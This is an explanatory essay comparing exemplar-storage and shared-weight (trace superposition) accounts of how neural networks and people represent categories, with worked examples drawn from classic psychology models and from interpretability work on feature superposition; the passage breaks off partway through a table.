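# How neural networks represent what a class has in common: stored instances or learned features

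## Instances, classes and two meanings of superposition

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples and is then used on new cases. A network that has learned from photographs of dogs will usually label a new photograph of a dog correctly, even though none of the earlier photographs matches it. The network must be applying something it learned from the earlier photographs, and researchers disagree about what form this takes inside the network.

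Psychologists asked the same question about people first. Knapp and Anderson (1983) argued in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage* that because events seldom repeat exactly, any creature that depends on learning has to sort its varied inputs into a few classes, such as friend, foe or food, and place new inputs in the right one. Psychologists call this ability categorization. An instance, which psychologists often call an exemplar, is one particular case that a learner has met, such as a dog, an image or a single use of a word.

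### Patterns, weights and overlap

A network consists of units, each of which holds a number called its activation. An instance enters the network as a list of activations, one per unit, called a pattern or a vector. Each connection between units has a weight, which can be positive or negative. In the simplest networks, a unit's activation is the sum of its incoming activations, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. In an example from Knapp and Anderson, a unit receives activations of 20, −10 and 2 through weights of 0.5, 0.2 and −1.0, so its own activation is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6.

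Activations change with every input. Weights change only when the network learns, so what a network keeps from its training is in its weights.

We can compare two patterns by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding the products, which gives their dot product. For (+1, −1, +1) and (+1, +1, +1), the dot product is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. When every activation is +1 or −1, the dot product is the number of units on which the patterns agree minus the number on which they differ. Two patterns are orthogonal when their dot product is zero.

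A network can store a link between two patterns by means of the outer product. Suppose that the pattern f = (+1, −1, +1) on three input units should call up the response g = (+1, −1) on two output units. The rule sets each weight to the activation of the output unit times the activation of the input unit:

| | from input unit 1 | from input unit 2 | from input unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to output unit 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
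| to output unit 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If f now appears on the input units, the output is (+3, −3), which is g three times over. If the new pattern (+1, +1, +1) appears, the output is (+1, −1), the same response at a third of the strength. The pattern (+1, +1, 0), which is orthogonal to f, produces nothing at all. In symbols, the weights are W = g fᵀ, and the response to any input x is

W x = g (f · x).

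Given a new pattern, the network returns the stored response g multiplied by the dot product of the new pattern and the stored pattern f. (Knapp and Anderson scale f to length one, so f itself returns exactly g.) The network generalizes without a separate mechanism, because the more a new input resembles the old one, the more strongly it produces the old response. The dot product is this network's similarity function, which is any rule that turns the overlap or distance between two instances into the influence of one on the other.

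The network stores several pairs by adding their outer products into the same table of weights. An input then retrieves every stored response at once, each in proportion to the overlap between the input and the pattern paired with that response. A stored pattern retrieves only its own response if the stored patterns are orthogonal, but when they overlap it also retrieves some of the others' responses, which is called interference. A network with N input units can store at most N orthogonal patterns, and Knapp and Anderson put the practical capacity lower.

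### What holds for the class and what holds for the item

A class-level regularity is something that holds across the members of a class and that a learner can apply to a new member. For example, dogs bark, so the next dog will probably bark. Item-specific knowledge is what a learner knows about one instance that does not follow from its class, such as the name of a neighbour's dog or its fear of bicycles.

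Research on language models, the networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, makes the same distinction between classes of words and individual words. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tracks a model's predictions during training for four classes of verbs that introduce their arguments with prepositions, including verbs of motion and "spray-load" verbs. The model has learned something about individual verbs when its predictions after any two verbs begin to differ. It has learned something about a class when its predictions after two verbs of that class are more alike than those after verbs of different classes.

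*Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits the representation of a word into an item component (*walk*, whether noun or verb), a class component (being a verb) and an idiosyncratic component (whatever is peculiar to *walk* as a verb). Item-specific knowledge covers both the item and idiosyncratic components.

What counts as an instance depends on the level of description. A particular verb is one member of the class of verbs, but it is also a class whose members are all the occasions of its use. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, found this difficulty in their own earlier model of word perception. That model contained no linguistic rules, only detectors for particular words, whose joint activity looked rule-governed. But it used a single detector for all occurrences of a word, so it avoided abstracting across words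 only by assuming an abstraction across the uses of each word.

### The prototype that nobody had seen

The experiments that started the psychological debate used patterns of dots. Michael Posner and Steven Keele scattered nine dots at random to make a prototype, the central pattern of a class. They made the other members by moving each dot a random distance in a random direction. Such classes have no definition that a person could state, and because the experimenter makes them up, participants have no prior experience of them.

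In a 1968 study, people learned to sort distortions of several prototypes without ever seeing the prototypes. They then classified the prototypes more easily than other new patterns from the same classes, according to the abstract, as reprinted by the software company Psychology Software Tools. People who had learned more varied patterns were also better at classifying highly distorted new ones.

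Looser standards may explain some of this second effect. Posner (1968), in *Coding Systems in Perception and Cognition*, a progress report to the agency that funded the work, described follow-up experiments in which people who had learned variable classes accepted more new patterns of every kind, including patterns that did not belong. People who had learned less variable classes were better at telling members from non-members.

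The same progress report describes an experiment by Frost, a member of Posner's group, who showed people a running series of dot patterns and asked whether each had appeared before. After seeing several distortions of a prototype, people called the prototype itself "old", though they had never seen it, as often as they correctly recognised patterns they had seen. Frost could use only a few distortions, and the data showed no clear effect of how distorted the patterns were, so the exact rates deserve little weight. But the result does suggest that the prototype felt familiar, as well as being easy to sort.

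Posner and Keele's 1970 paper added a delay of a week, over which people's ability to classify the patterns they had memorised declined more than their ability to classify the prototype. Posner's group obtained this result more than once, and a group at the University of Minnesota found a similar result with the same materials.

People may form an average as they learn, store it, and compare new patterns with it. That would explain why they classify the prototype well, and a separate record of the average could outlast the records of the instances.

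The results could also arise without a stored average. Suppose a person stores only the distortions and judges a new pattern by its total similarity to all of them. Two distortions of one prototype differ by two sets of random movements, while the prototype differs from each distortion by only one. On average, the squared distance between two distortions is therefore twice the squared distance between a distortion and the prototype. Because the prototype is close to all the stored distortions, it will do better than most new distortions even though memory contains no record of it. A pattern the person has already studied has a different advantage, because it matches one record perfectly, but it loses that advantage as the record fades. The prototype's advantage depends on many records, so the loss of any one of them reduces it less. Knapp and Anderson acknowledge that defenders of exemplar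 models, such as Hintzman and Ludlam (1980), could explain many of the findings this way.

In their 1968 abstract, Posner and Keele left open whether people form the abstraction while learning the patterns or only when they first see the prototype in the test. A later task from the same group did not settle the question. People marked on a grid of lights where the prototype's dots were most likely to be, and early data suggested that they did more than copy one remembered pattern. But they could have averaged stored instances on the spot as easily as recalled an average already in memory.

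Knapp and Anderson noticed that both explanations assume memory holds each description separately, whether it holds one average per class or a record of each member. They proposed instead that all the patterns use the same connections. When the network adds up many instances, their random deviations tend to cancel and what the instances have in common accumulates, so a prototype effect needs neither a stored average nor separate records.

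### Two things called superposition

This adding-up is one of two quite different things that researchers call superposition.

In the psychology of the 1980s, "superposition" described how memory stores experience. McClelland and Rumelhart define the trace of an event as the change it makes in the weights. The trace is not a copy of the event, but the network can use it to re-create the event's whole pattern from a part. In *trace superposition*, each trace is spread over many connections, each connection takes part in many traces, and the traces are added together in a single set of weights.

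Their smallest demonstration used a network of eight units, each connected to the other seven. They presented one pattern ten times, then a second, orthogonal pattern ten times. The final weights were the sum of the weights each pattern would have produced alone, and the network responded to the first pattern as strongly as it had before learning the second. This approach appealed partly because a memory that stores every experience separately seems to need unlimited storage and some way to search it all.

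Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks, has used "superposition" in another sense, concerning features, since Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) published *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is, roughly, a property that a network represents separately and that can recur in many inputs, such as a floppy ear in a picture. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions without committing firmly to any. In the networks they consider, each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation that can be present more or less strongly. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

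Two units allow only two orthogonal directions. A network can still represent a third feature on them if the directions overlap, and in spaces with thousands of dimensions a great many directions can be nearly orthogonal. The overlap again causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity of others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. *Feature superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues produced it in small artificial networks. They acknowledge that the idea was not new. They also mention the related idea of model superposition, which packs several whole networks into one set of weights and is closer to what the psychologists meant.

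People confuse trace superposition with feature superposition partly because the arithmetic is similar. Both add vectors, and in both the dot product determines the interference. Trace superposition adds up traces of past inputs in the weights, where the sum stays when the input changes. In feature superposition, the network adds up the features present in the current input, and the sum lasts only as long as the activations for that input.

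A network can have feature superposition without trace superposition, or the reverse. If it gives every feature its own unit, it has no feature superposition, but thousands of instances may still have left traces in the same weights. Conversely, a memory could store each instance separately even though many features overlap within the stored patterns. Modern networks learn through many small changes to shared weights, so they have trace superposition at least in a loose sense. The sense is loose because each change depends on the weights left by earlier ones, so the result is not simply the sum of the changes each instance would have made alone.

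The two senses nearly coincide in one case. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a limited number of examples and found that the networks represented the training examples themselves as directions. They call such a direction a data-point feature, as opposed to a generalizing feature, which is a direction for a property found in many examples. So "instances in superposition" can mean either that the traces of instances share weights or that the directions for instances overlap in the activations.

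### Five instances

A very small class is enough to compare the accounts. It has five instances, each a pattern over five units. Every instance would be (+1, +1, +1, +1, +1) except that one sign is flipped, in a different place each time:

| | unit 1 | unit 2 | unit 3 | unit 4 | unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| instance 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| instance 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| instance 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
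| instance 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| instance 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The prototype is (+1, +1, +1, +1, +1), and the network never receives it during training. The class-level regularity is that each unit is usually at +1. The item-specific knowledge is which unit differs in which instance. Suppose that after learning the five instances, the network responds strongly to the prototype, as Posner and Keele's volunteers did. Where, if anywhere, does the network store what the five instances have in common?

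One view is that the network stores the five instances separately, and what they share emerges only when it compares a new pattern with all of them. A second is that it adds their traces together in the same weights, where the common part builds up and the differences largely cancel. A third is that it learns one or more features the instances have in common, each with its own direction, and responds to the prototype because the prototype has those features too.

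## The view that instances are stored separately

In psychology, the exemplar view is the idea that memory stores instances separately. Its proponents claim that people can judge a new case without general knowledge. They can still accept that such knowledge exists, since parents and teachers often supply it in words.

### The context model

In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) gave the view a mathematical form that later exemplar models built on. They described each instance by its values on a few dimensions, such as colour, form, size and position. Two instances have a similarity of 1 on a dimension if they match, and a similarity s between 0 and 1 if they differ. Their overall similarity is the product of these numbers, so instances that differ on two dimensions have a similarity of s × s. In their model, the probability that a person puts a new case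 in class A is its total similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its total similarity to all stored instances.

Medin and Schaffer defend multiplying similarities with the example of a mannequin, which resembles a human being in many ways, though no one calls it human. If people added the similarities, one difference could hardly outweigh them, but when the similarities are multiplied, a single factor near zero brings the overall similarity close to zero.

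Multiplication also makes close neighbours count for much more than distant ones. If s is 0.3, a new case that differs from one stored instance on one dimension and from another on three has a total similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. A case that differs from both on two dimensions has a total of only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the average number of differences is the same. Prototype models that add up differences dimension by dimension are not sensitive to such close neighbours, so Medin and Schaffer could test the two kinds of model against each other.

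In the last of Medin and Schaffer's four experiments, 32 people learned to sort eleven cards with triangles or hexagons on them, then judged those cards and five others. People called an unfamiliar card "new" 38% of the time when it closely resembled two of the training cards, but only 24% when it closely resembled four. The context model's predictions of how accurately people would sort each card had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the results, compared with 0.41 for the best additive model. But only half of the participants learned all eleven cards, and Medin and Schaffer describe the context model's quantitative advantage across the experiments as generally small.

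The context model can also explain why people forget memorised instances faster than they forget the prototype, a finding that had seemed to require a stored average. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a rise in s, because fading records become harder to tell apart. In their worked example, class A contains the patterns 1111, 1110 and 0001, and class B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. When s rises from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy on the old pattern 0011 falls from 90% to 66%, and accuracy on the new pattern 1000 falls from 91% to 69%. (Medin and Schaffer print 91% and 63% for the old pattern, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The old pattern loses more because its perfect match to its own record counts for less relative to the other similarities.

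### The Generalized Context Model

In 1986 Robert Nosofsky extended the context model to dimensions that vary continuously, such as length. According to Nosofsky's home page at Indiana University, the resulting Generalized Context Model formalizes the idea that people store many individual examples of a category and classify objects by their similarity to them. It does so in three steps. The distance between a new case x and a stored instance y is

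d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

where each w is an attention weight, which is large for a dimension that matters to the task. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y)).

The constant c is the sensitivity. When it is high, only very close instances have much influence. Finally, the probability of choosing class A is the same ratio as before:

P(A | x) = (total similarity of x to stored members of A) / (total similarity of x to all stored instances).

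This distance suits dimensions that people can attend to separately, such as size and colour. For dimensions that people perceive as a whole, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, modellers usually use straight-line distance. The distance given here is a sum over dimensions, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the context model's multiplication rule is a special case. Nosofsky designed his model for people, but researchers have since fitted it to the language model GPT-J.

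Total similarity has uses beyond choosing between classes. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky used it to account for whether people recognise a case as one they have seen before, and explored it as a measure of how typical a case seems.

The five instances from the previous section show how much depends on c. The distance between two patterns is the number of units on which they differ. The prototype is at distance 1 from every stored instance. Each stored instance is at distance 0 from itself and 2 from each of the other four.

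| pattern | total similarity | at c = 1 | at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prototype, never met | 5 exp(−c) | 1.84 | 0.68 |
| any stored instance | 1 + 4 exp(−2c) | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| new pattern with units 1 and 2 at −1 | 2 exp(−c) + 3 exp(−3c) | 0.89 | 0.28 |

The prototype should seem more familiar than any stored instance at c = 1, but less familiar at c = 2, even though the five records are the same. The switch happens at c = ln 4, or about 1.39.

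This helps defenders of the exemplar view, but it also makes the view hard to test, because a modeller who can choose a new c for each task can fit a prototype advantage or an instance advantage after the fact. Nosofsky and Johansen reply that similarity does vary with context, because people change what they attend to and how finely they discriminate, and that principles of adaptive learning may explain how they do it. If so, the theory would be more constrained than the formula alone. Until someone can determine c independently, a prototype effect is weak evidence about what memory contains.

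### MINERVA 2, step by step

The context model gives the probability of a choice, but it does not explain how people can call a prototype to mind. *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) presents MINERVA 2, a simulated memory that can produce a prototype. In MINERVA 2, every experience a person attends to leaves its own trace, even if it repeats an earlier one, so ten meetings with the same dog leave ten traces.

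A trace is a list of properties, each marked +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the property is unknown. Learning copies the properties of an experience into a new trace, perhaps with gaps, and forgetting turns more of them into zeros. A cue p then makes contact with all the traces at once. Its similarity to a trace t is

S = (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … ) / N,

where N is the number of properties known in the cue, the trace or both. The cue activates the trace by the cube of this similarity, A = S³. Memory returns an "echo", which is the sum of all the traces, each multiplied by its activation:

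echo = A₁T₁ + A₂T₂ + …

The activations also add up to a single number, the intensity of the echo, which Hintzman treats as a signal of familiarity.

Cubing keeps many poor matches from outweighing a good one. Without it, four traces with a similarity of 0.2 would together count as much as one with a similarity of 0.8. Cubing turns 0.2 into 0.008 and 0.8 into 0.512, so it would take 64 of the weaker traces to equal the stronger one.

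With the five instances in memory, the prototype has a similarity of 0.6 to each trace and activates each by 0.216. The echo is +0.65 on every unit, which is the prototype at reduced strength. If instance 1 is the cue, it activates its own trace by 1 and the others by only 0.008. The echo is then −0.97 on unit 1 and +1.02 on the other units, so memory returns instance 1 almost unchanged. Without the cubing, the echo would be −0.2 on unit 1 and +1.4 elsewhere, and the one thing that distinguishes instance 1 would nearly have vanished. (That uncubed echo is exactly what a memory with all five traces added together would return, and a larger memory of the same kind can reproduce the cubed one.)

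Hintzman's simulations used three classes with 3, 6 and 9 instances. Each class had a random name of ten properties and a random prototype of thirteen, and each instance was the prototype with four properties reversed. Hintzman stored the 18 instances with their class names, then used a name alone as the cue. Over 20 runs, the echoes' average correlations with the prototypes were 0.62, 0.73 and 0.79 for the classes of 3, 6 and 9. In one typical run with the class of nine, the echo had the wrong sign on only one property, so it was closer to the prototype than any stored instance.

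Forgetting in the simulated memory was also roughly like forgetting in people. When Hintzman erased about three quarters of the stored properties, classification of the prototypes declined less than classification of the stored instances. The overall decline was greater than in people, but storing six copies of each instance reduced it.

MINERVA 2 classified new patterns better after learning instances close to the prototype, which seemed to conflict with Posner and Keele's finding that people did better after learning highly varied instances. Hintzman pointed out that Posner and Keele's volunteers had practised until they reached a set standard, so those with the harder, more varied patterns had practised longer. Homa and Cultice (1984) held the amount of practice constant and found that people, too, did better after learning the less varied patterns. When Hintzman gave MINERVA 2 ten copies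 of each moderately varied instance but only one copy of each less varied instance, the advantage mostly shifted to the more varied instances.

Elio and Anderson (1981) reported a result that is harder for the exemplar view to explain. They taught people descriptions of the members of two fictional clubs. Some test descriptions matched two of the learned ones on the same property. Others matched two learned ones just as well, but on a different property each time. People did better when the property was the same, and Elio and Anderson concluded that people had stored a generalization about it.

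In a simplified version of this task, MINERVA 2 at first showed no reliable difference, with 71% correct when the stored instances shared the matching properties and 68% when they did not. Hintzman then fed the echo back into memory as a new cue, which lets similar traces reinforce one another. After two rounds the figures were 72% and 57%. The simulation reproduces the direction of the human result, but nearly all of the difference comes from lower accuracy when the instances did not share the properties. It would be more convincing if sharing them had raised accuracy.

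### Classes that nobody prepared

The best argument for generalizing only when needed is that people can generalize about classes they have never considered before. *Retrieving General and Specific Information From Stored Knowledge of Specifics* (McClelland, 1981) illustrates this with a network containing one unit for each of 27 members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each unit was linked to units for the person's name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation.

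When McClelland activated the unit for "Jet", the network activated "twenties", "junior high school" and "single", although no Jet had all three properties. The network could respond just as well to an arbitrary combination of properties. When he activated "twenties" and "junior high school" together, it returned "burglar", the occupation of all four people who fitted the description. A memory that stored its generalizations in advance would need to store one for every such combination.

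In this network too, a single parameter controlled whether the output reflected the class or the instance. McClelland deleted the occupation of a Jet called Lance and then used his name as the cue. When competition between the units for individuals was weak, the network filled in "burglar" from people similar to Lance. When McClelland raised the strength of the competition from 0.03 to 0.05, Lance's unit suppressed the others and the occupation stayed blank. Weak competition is useful for guessing, while stronger competition helps separate what is stored about Lance from what is merely plausible.

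### Storage and search

A memory that stores instances separately grows with every experience. If each instance is a pattern over n units, m instances take up m × n numbers. A table of weights linking n units to n units takes up n × n numbers, however many instances go into it. Separate storage therefore needs more space once the instances outnumber the units.

Hintzman avoids the problem of search by having the cue reach every trace at once, so retrieval need not slow down as memory grows. Medin and Schaffer suppose that a cue retrieves whatever resembles it, possibly just one record, without being compared with everything in memory. They also allow records to leave out whatever the person was not attending to. These replies deal better with retrieval time than with storage space. Parallel retrieval needs some mechanism to make the comparison at every trace, and Hintzman's simulations each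 used fewer than 200 traces, too few to show whether the scheme would work for a lifetime of experience.

Storing instances separately takes more space, but it makes learning simple. Each new experience adds a trace without changing the old ones, so the system needs no method for determining when to revise a general description.

### Where the dimensions come from

A more serious difficulty is that all these models start from a list of properties that someone has already chosen. Two dogs can be similar in size, coat or bark, but to compare their coats, a learner must already have a general dimension that applies to many dogs. The learner therefore seems to need some abstraction before it can make its first comparison.

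Hintzman's MINERVA 2 assumes a large stock of primitive properties that people do not learn from experience, from basic colours and odours to relations such as "before" and "greater than". Medin and Schaffer admit that they cannot specify the dimensions of the dot patterns used in many of the experiments they want to explain. Nosofsky's model takes its dimensions from multidimensional scaling, which arranges stimuli in a space so that the ones people find similar are close together. This is a reasonable way to predict people's choices, but it uses the representation people already have, so it cannot explain how they acquired it.

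The attention weights raise a related worry, since a modeller can choose whichever weights fit the data. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, dealt with this by building a network that learns the attention weights. It has one input unit for each dimension and one hidden unit, between input and output, for each training instance. Each hidden unit becomes active according to how similar the current case is to its own instance, by the rule of the Generalized Context Model. It then passes its activation to the class units through connection weights that can be positive or negative. When the network makes an error, it adjusts both the connection weights and the attention weights in small steps that reduce the error.

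When four instances lie at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in one class and the two on the right in another, ALCOVE increases attention to the horizontal dimension and reduces attention to the vertical one. This moves the classes farther apart and the members of each class closer together. ALCOVE cannot stretch the space diagonally, and people, too, tend to take longer to learn classes with a diagonal boundary.

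Kruschke also trained the network on a simple rule with two exceptions, and presented the exceptions four times as often as the cases that followed the rule. The network did better on the exceptions at first, but did better on the rule-following cases once attention had moved away from the irrelevant dimension. Kruschke called this a provocative demonstration and had no human results to compare it with.

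Learned attention makes the exemplar view more plausible, but it also departs from a pure version of that view, because part of what ALCOVE learns about a class lies outside its stored instances. Each attention strength is learned from errors on all the instances and affects every later comparison. The dimensions are given in advance, and Kruschke says the model is meant to find which of them matter, not to discover new representations.

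Kruschke also describes a version that saves space by scattering hidden units across the whole range of possible inputs instead of tying them to instances. Both versions fitted human data well in some situations, though Kruschke saw advantages in the one that uses instances. Because the scattered version can also fit the data well, it is harder to infer from people's behaviour that they store each instance.

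### Ambridge's change of mind

Language is a particularly hard case for the exemplar view because speakers constantly produce and understand forms they have never heard. Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, nevertheless argued that children do this by analogy with many stored examples, giving more weight to those that most resemble the target in the ways that matter for the task. Ambridge applied this argument to word meanings, inflected words, short sequences of words, sentence constructions and speech sounds, and held that children don't need independently stored abstractions, such as formal rules, for any of them.

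The journal published a set of replies. *What does a radical exemplar view not predict?* points out that people learn some categories much more easily than others from the same number of examples, and that some remain difficult even after long training. The number of stored examples cannot explain this, but a similarity function might if its dimensions suited some categories better than others. The commentary also cites inferences that seem to depend on a hierarchy of concepts. *Abstractions are good for brains and machines* disputes Ambridge's reading of neuroscience and computer science, arguing that both fields provide substantial evidence against storing only exemplars.

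Mahowald, Kachergis and Frank asked in their commentary what counts as an exemplar model. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (Misra and Kim, 2023) summarises their argument that language models such as BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, fit neither side of the dispute. These models have no explicit store of abstractions and do not keep individual examples. Their weights hold a compressed summary of the training text, shaped by the task of predicting words.

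Misra and Kim gave BERT an invented word such as "wug" in a single sentence that showed its class, such as noun or adjective, and trained only the vector that represented the new word. As training went on, the vector moved towards those of known words of the same class. They then skipped the training and instead gave new words vectors picked at random from the region that a class occupied in a two-dimensional summary of the word vectors. BERT told the classes apart with an accuracy of 70% to 93%, depending on the pair of classes, compared with 50% for guessing.

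Misra and Kim take this as support for the idea that abstraction can come from encoding examples, but it may fit a feature account just as well. The two-dimensional summary discards most of what is specific to each known word, yet what remains is enough to make a new word behave like a noun or a verb. The "exemplars" are also whole words, which already combine many separate uses, as in McClelland and Rumelhart's earlier model of word perception.

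By then Ambridge had given up the original position. In *Abstractions made of exemplars*, Ambridge (2020) agreed with the commentators who had called the choice between exemplars and abstractions something of a false dichotomy. In the revised account, people still store every example they hear, subject to attention, decay and interference, but they also re-represent the examples at several levels of abstraction when they use language. Ambridge offered the language models BERT and ELMo as simulations of this process. They illustrate the re-representation better than the storage, because after training neither model contains a list of the sentences it was trained on.

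## The view that instances are added together in the same weights

The simplest way to store instances together is to associate each one with itself using the outer-product rule and add up the resulting weight matrices. Knapp and Anderson added weights this way, while McClelland and Rumelhart used an error-correcting learning rule.

### Adding up the five instances

When a network links an instance to itself, the weight between two units is +1 if their activations agree and −1 if they differ. In the example with five instances, units 1 and 2 differ in instances 1 and 2 and agree in the other three, so the weight between them in the sum of the five tables is 3 − 2 = 1. All the other weights in the memory are also 1, if we leave out connections from units to themselves.

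Suppose each unit now adds up its inputs from the other four, then switches to +1 if the total is positive and to −1 if it is negative. If the total is zero, the unit stays as it is.

| pattern shown | inputs to units 1 to 5 | pattern after the update |
|---|---|---|
| prototype, never met | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | prototype |
| instance 1 | 4, 2, 2, 2, 2 | prototype |
| new pattern with units 1 and 2 at −1 | 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | prototype |

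The prototype is stable, although the network never met it. A stored instance is not stable, because the other units "correct" its flipped unit and turn it into the prototype. The prototype is therefore an attractor, a state to which the network returns from nearby states. (So is its mirror image, with every unit at −1, which nobody intended to store.)

A single presentation of the prototype would have produced the same weights. Nobody could tell from the weights that there had been five instances, or which unit differed in which instance.

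Yet the response is still a sum of the stored instances. If the network has stored m patterns x¹, x², … xᵐ and receives a probe q, the inputs to its units are

h = (x¹ · q) x¹ + (x² · q) x² + … + (xᵐ · q) xᵐ − m q.

As with stored pairs, each instance contributes in proportion to its overlap with the probe. The last term removes the self-connections, each of which would otherwise have weight m.

The prototype has an overlap of 3 with every instance, so the weighted sum is 9 on each unit, and subtracting the self-connection's contribution of 5 leaves 4. Instance 1 has an overlap of 5 with itself and 1 with each of the others. Its weighted sum is −1 on unit 1 and 7 on the other units. Removing the self-connections changes these sums to 4 on unit 1 and 2 on the others. With self-connections, unit 1 would have kept its minus sign, but only because it was receiving its own activation as input.

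Without the cubing that let Hintzman's MINERVA 2 return instance 1 almost unchanged, this memory returns the prototype.

### From a few dot patterns to many

Adding instances together does not always erase them. Knapp and Anderson write each instance as the class average p plus its own deviation d. If the network links n instances to the same response g, such as the name of the class, its weights are

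W = n g pᵀ + g (d¹ + d² + … + dⁿ)ᵀ.

The part that comes from the average grows in proportion to n. If the deviations are random and independent, their sum grows only with the square root of n. Going from one instance to 24 makes the part from the average 24 times as strong but the summed deviations only about five times as strong. The response to a new pattern therefore depends on its similarity to each instance when there are few, and mostly on its similarity to the average when there are many.

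To test this on people, Knapp and Anderson used classes of 1, 6 and 24 dot patterns. Each class had 24 learning trials, so a class of one meant seeing the same pattern 24 times. All fifteen people who provided usable data classified the single studied pattern correctly every time. In larger classes, accuracy was lower on studied patterns but higher on prototypes and other new patterns.

Like Nosofsky's model, this one depends on its similarity function, but Knapp and Anderson set that function using a separate measurement. They assumed that each dot activates a patch of units, with activation falling off exponentially with distance. A length constant sets the patch's width. They then asked ten other people to rate the similarity of pairs of patterns, and found that a length constant of 14.5 screen units gave a correlation of 0.97 between the ratings and the model's dot products.

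With the same length constant, the simulated memory reproduced the main result of the sorting experiment. It responded most strongly to the studied pattern in the class of one, and its responses to studied and new patterns were closer together in the class of 24. A much shorter length constant would have favoured the studied patterns, because their patches would hardly have overlapped.

These results are evidence against a memory that treats all classes alike, but they do not show that people add their traces together. Knapp and Anderson concede that a model storing only the average of each class can also predict the results, since the average of 24 distortions is usually closer to the true prototype than a single distortion is. An exemplar model with the same similarity function could predict them too.

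Adding traces and storing an average can lead to different predictions. Suppose one group studies two patterns four times each and another studies eight patterns once each, with all the patterns equally far from the prototype. If traces are summed, both groups should respond equally to the prototype, but the first group should respond much more strongly to a studied pattern. A stored average would produce no such difference.

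A network that adds traces together can still put unlike things in the same class without averaging them. Knapp and Anderson give the example of the letters "A" and "a", which have the same name but look different. If their patterns are orthogonal, the network can link both to the name without treating a shape halfway between them as the ideal letter.

### Learning only what was not predicted

In plain addition, an event leaves the same trace whatever the network already knows. McClelland and Rumelhart instead used the delta rule, in which the trace depends on an error. Each unit in their network receives an external input from the pattern shown and an internal input from the other units. The activations settle over 50 cycles, and the weights then change as follows:

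error of unit i = external input to i − internal input to i

change in the weight from j to i = S × (error of i) × (activation of j)

S is a constant that sets the size of the weight changes. If the external input to a unit is 1 and the other units already supply 0.8, the error is 0.2, so the event changes the weights into that unit by a fifth as much as it would if the other units supplied nothing. Once the other units supply the full 1, those weights stop changing.

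Repeated meetings with the same dog therefore leave smaller and smaller traces, whereas in MINERVA 2 each meeting leaves a full copy. McClelland and Rumelhart link this to the finding that people learn better when practice sessions are spread out. A person who has forgotten part of the material makes larger errors and so learns more from the next session. This supports error correction but not necessarily shared storage, because Kruschke's ALCOVE also learns from errors, yet gives each instance its own unit.

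The delta rule also handles overlapping patterns better than plain addition does. If any set of weights lets the units predict one another correctly in every pattern, the rule will find such a set through repeated presentation of the patterns, even if they are not orthogonal.

### Fifty dogs, then cats and bagels

McClelland and Rumelhart imagined a boy who sees fifty dogs, each once and each with a different name. Their network had 24 units, 16 for a dog's appearance and 8 for its name. The prototype dog was a random series of +1s and −1s on the appearance units. To make each dog, they flipped each of these values with probability 0.2, so a typical dog differed from the prototype on about three units. The names were random patterns.

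The network adjusted its weights after each dog, and most of each adjustment then decayed, leaving a small permanent change. After fifty dogs, the weights matched the correlations within the prototype well, with some irregularities left by the most recent dogs. The network could complete the prototype when given part of it, and responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it. It did not link any name to the prototype, because no name had appeared more than once.

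A network that averaged all its inputs would be of little use if someone had to sort them into classes first, so in the next simulation McClelland and Rumelhart stored three classes in one set of weights. The dog and cat prototypes agreed on 12 of the 16 visual units, and the bagel prototype was orthogonal to both. The names were orthogonal to one another. The network received fifty distorted examples of each class, and this time each element of the appearance and the name had a 0.1 probability of flipping.

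When McClelland and Rumelhart then presented a name alone, the network produced the right sign on all 16 visual units. When they presented an appearance alone, it produced the right sign on all eight name units. The network did not noticeably mix the dog pattern into the cat pattern, although the two were similar.

They repeated the simulation with zeros in place of the names. The network could still restore any of the three appearances from a part unique to it, while a part that fitted both the dog and the cat produced a blend of the two. The network had in effect separated the classes without labels, because units that tended to vary together came to support one another.

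In another simulation, the boy repeatedly met two dogs, Rover and Fido, as well as a series of new dogs that his father called "dog". After 50 learning cycles, the name "Rover" retrieved Rover's appearance and the name "dog" retrieved the prototype, although the two appearances differed on only one unit. The delta rule had built strong weights between that unit and the parts of the name that distinguished Rover. The same weights can therefore store both a class and its members, at least when something else, such as a name, helps to tell them apart.

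### Memory for particular strings of letters

Whittlesea's 1983 experiments were a harder test for the model because they seemed to favour separate storage. People copied letter strings that differed from a prototype string in one or more places, and later tried to identify strings flashed briefly on a screen. In one experiment, their chance of identifying a letter rose by 0.27 for strings they had copied, but by only 0.16 for new strings equally far from the prototype.

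McClelland and Rumelhart simulated all seven of Whittlesea's experiments, using four units for each of the five letters. They added an eighth that Whittlesea had not run. Three of the eight show how the advantage moves between the prototype and the studied strings. The table gives the improvement on each kind of test string, with an asterisk for studied strings:

| strings studied | source | prototype | one letter changed | two letters changed | three letters changed |
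|---|---|---|---|---|---|
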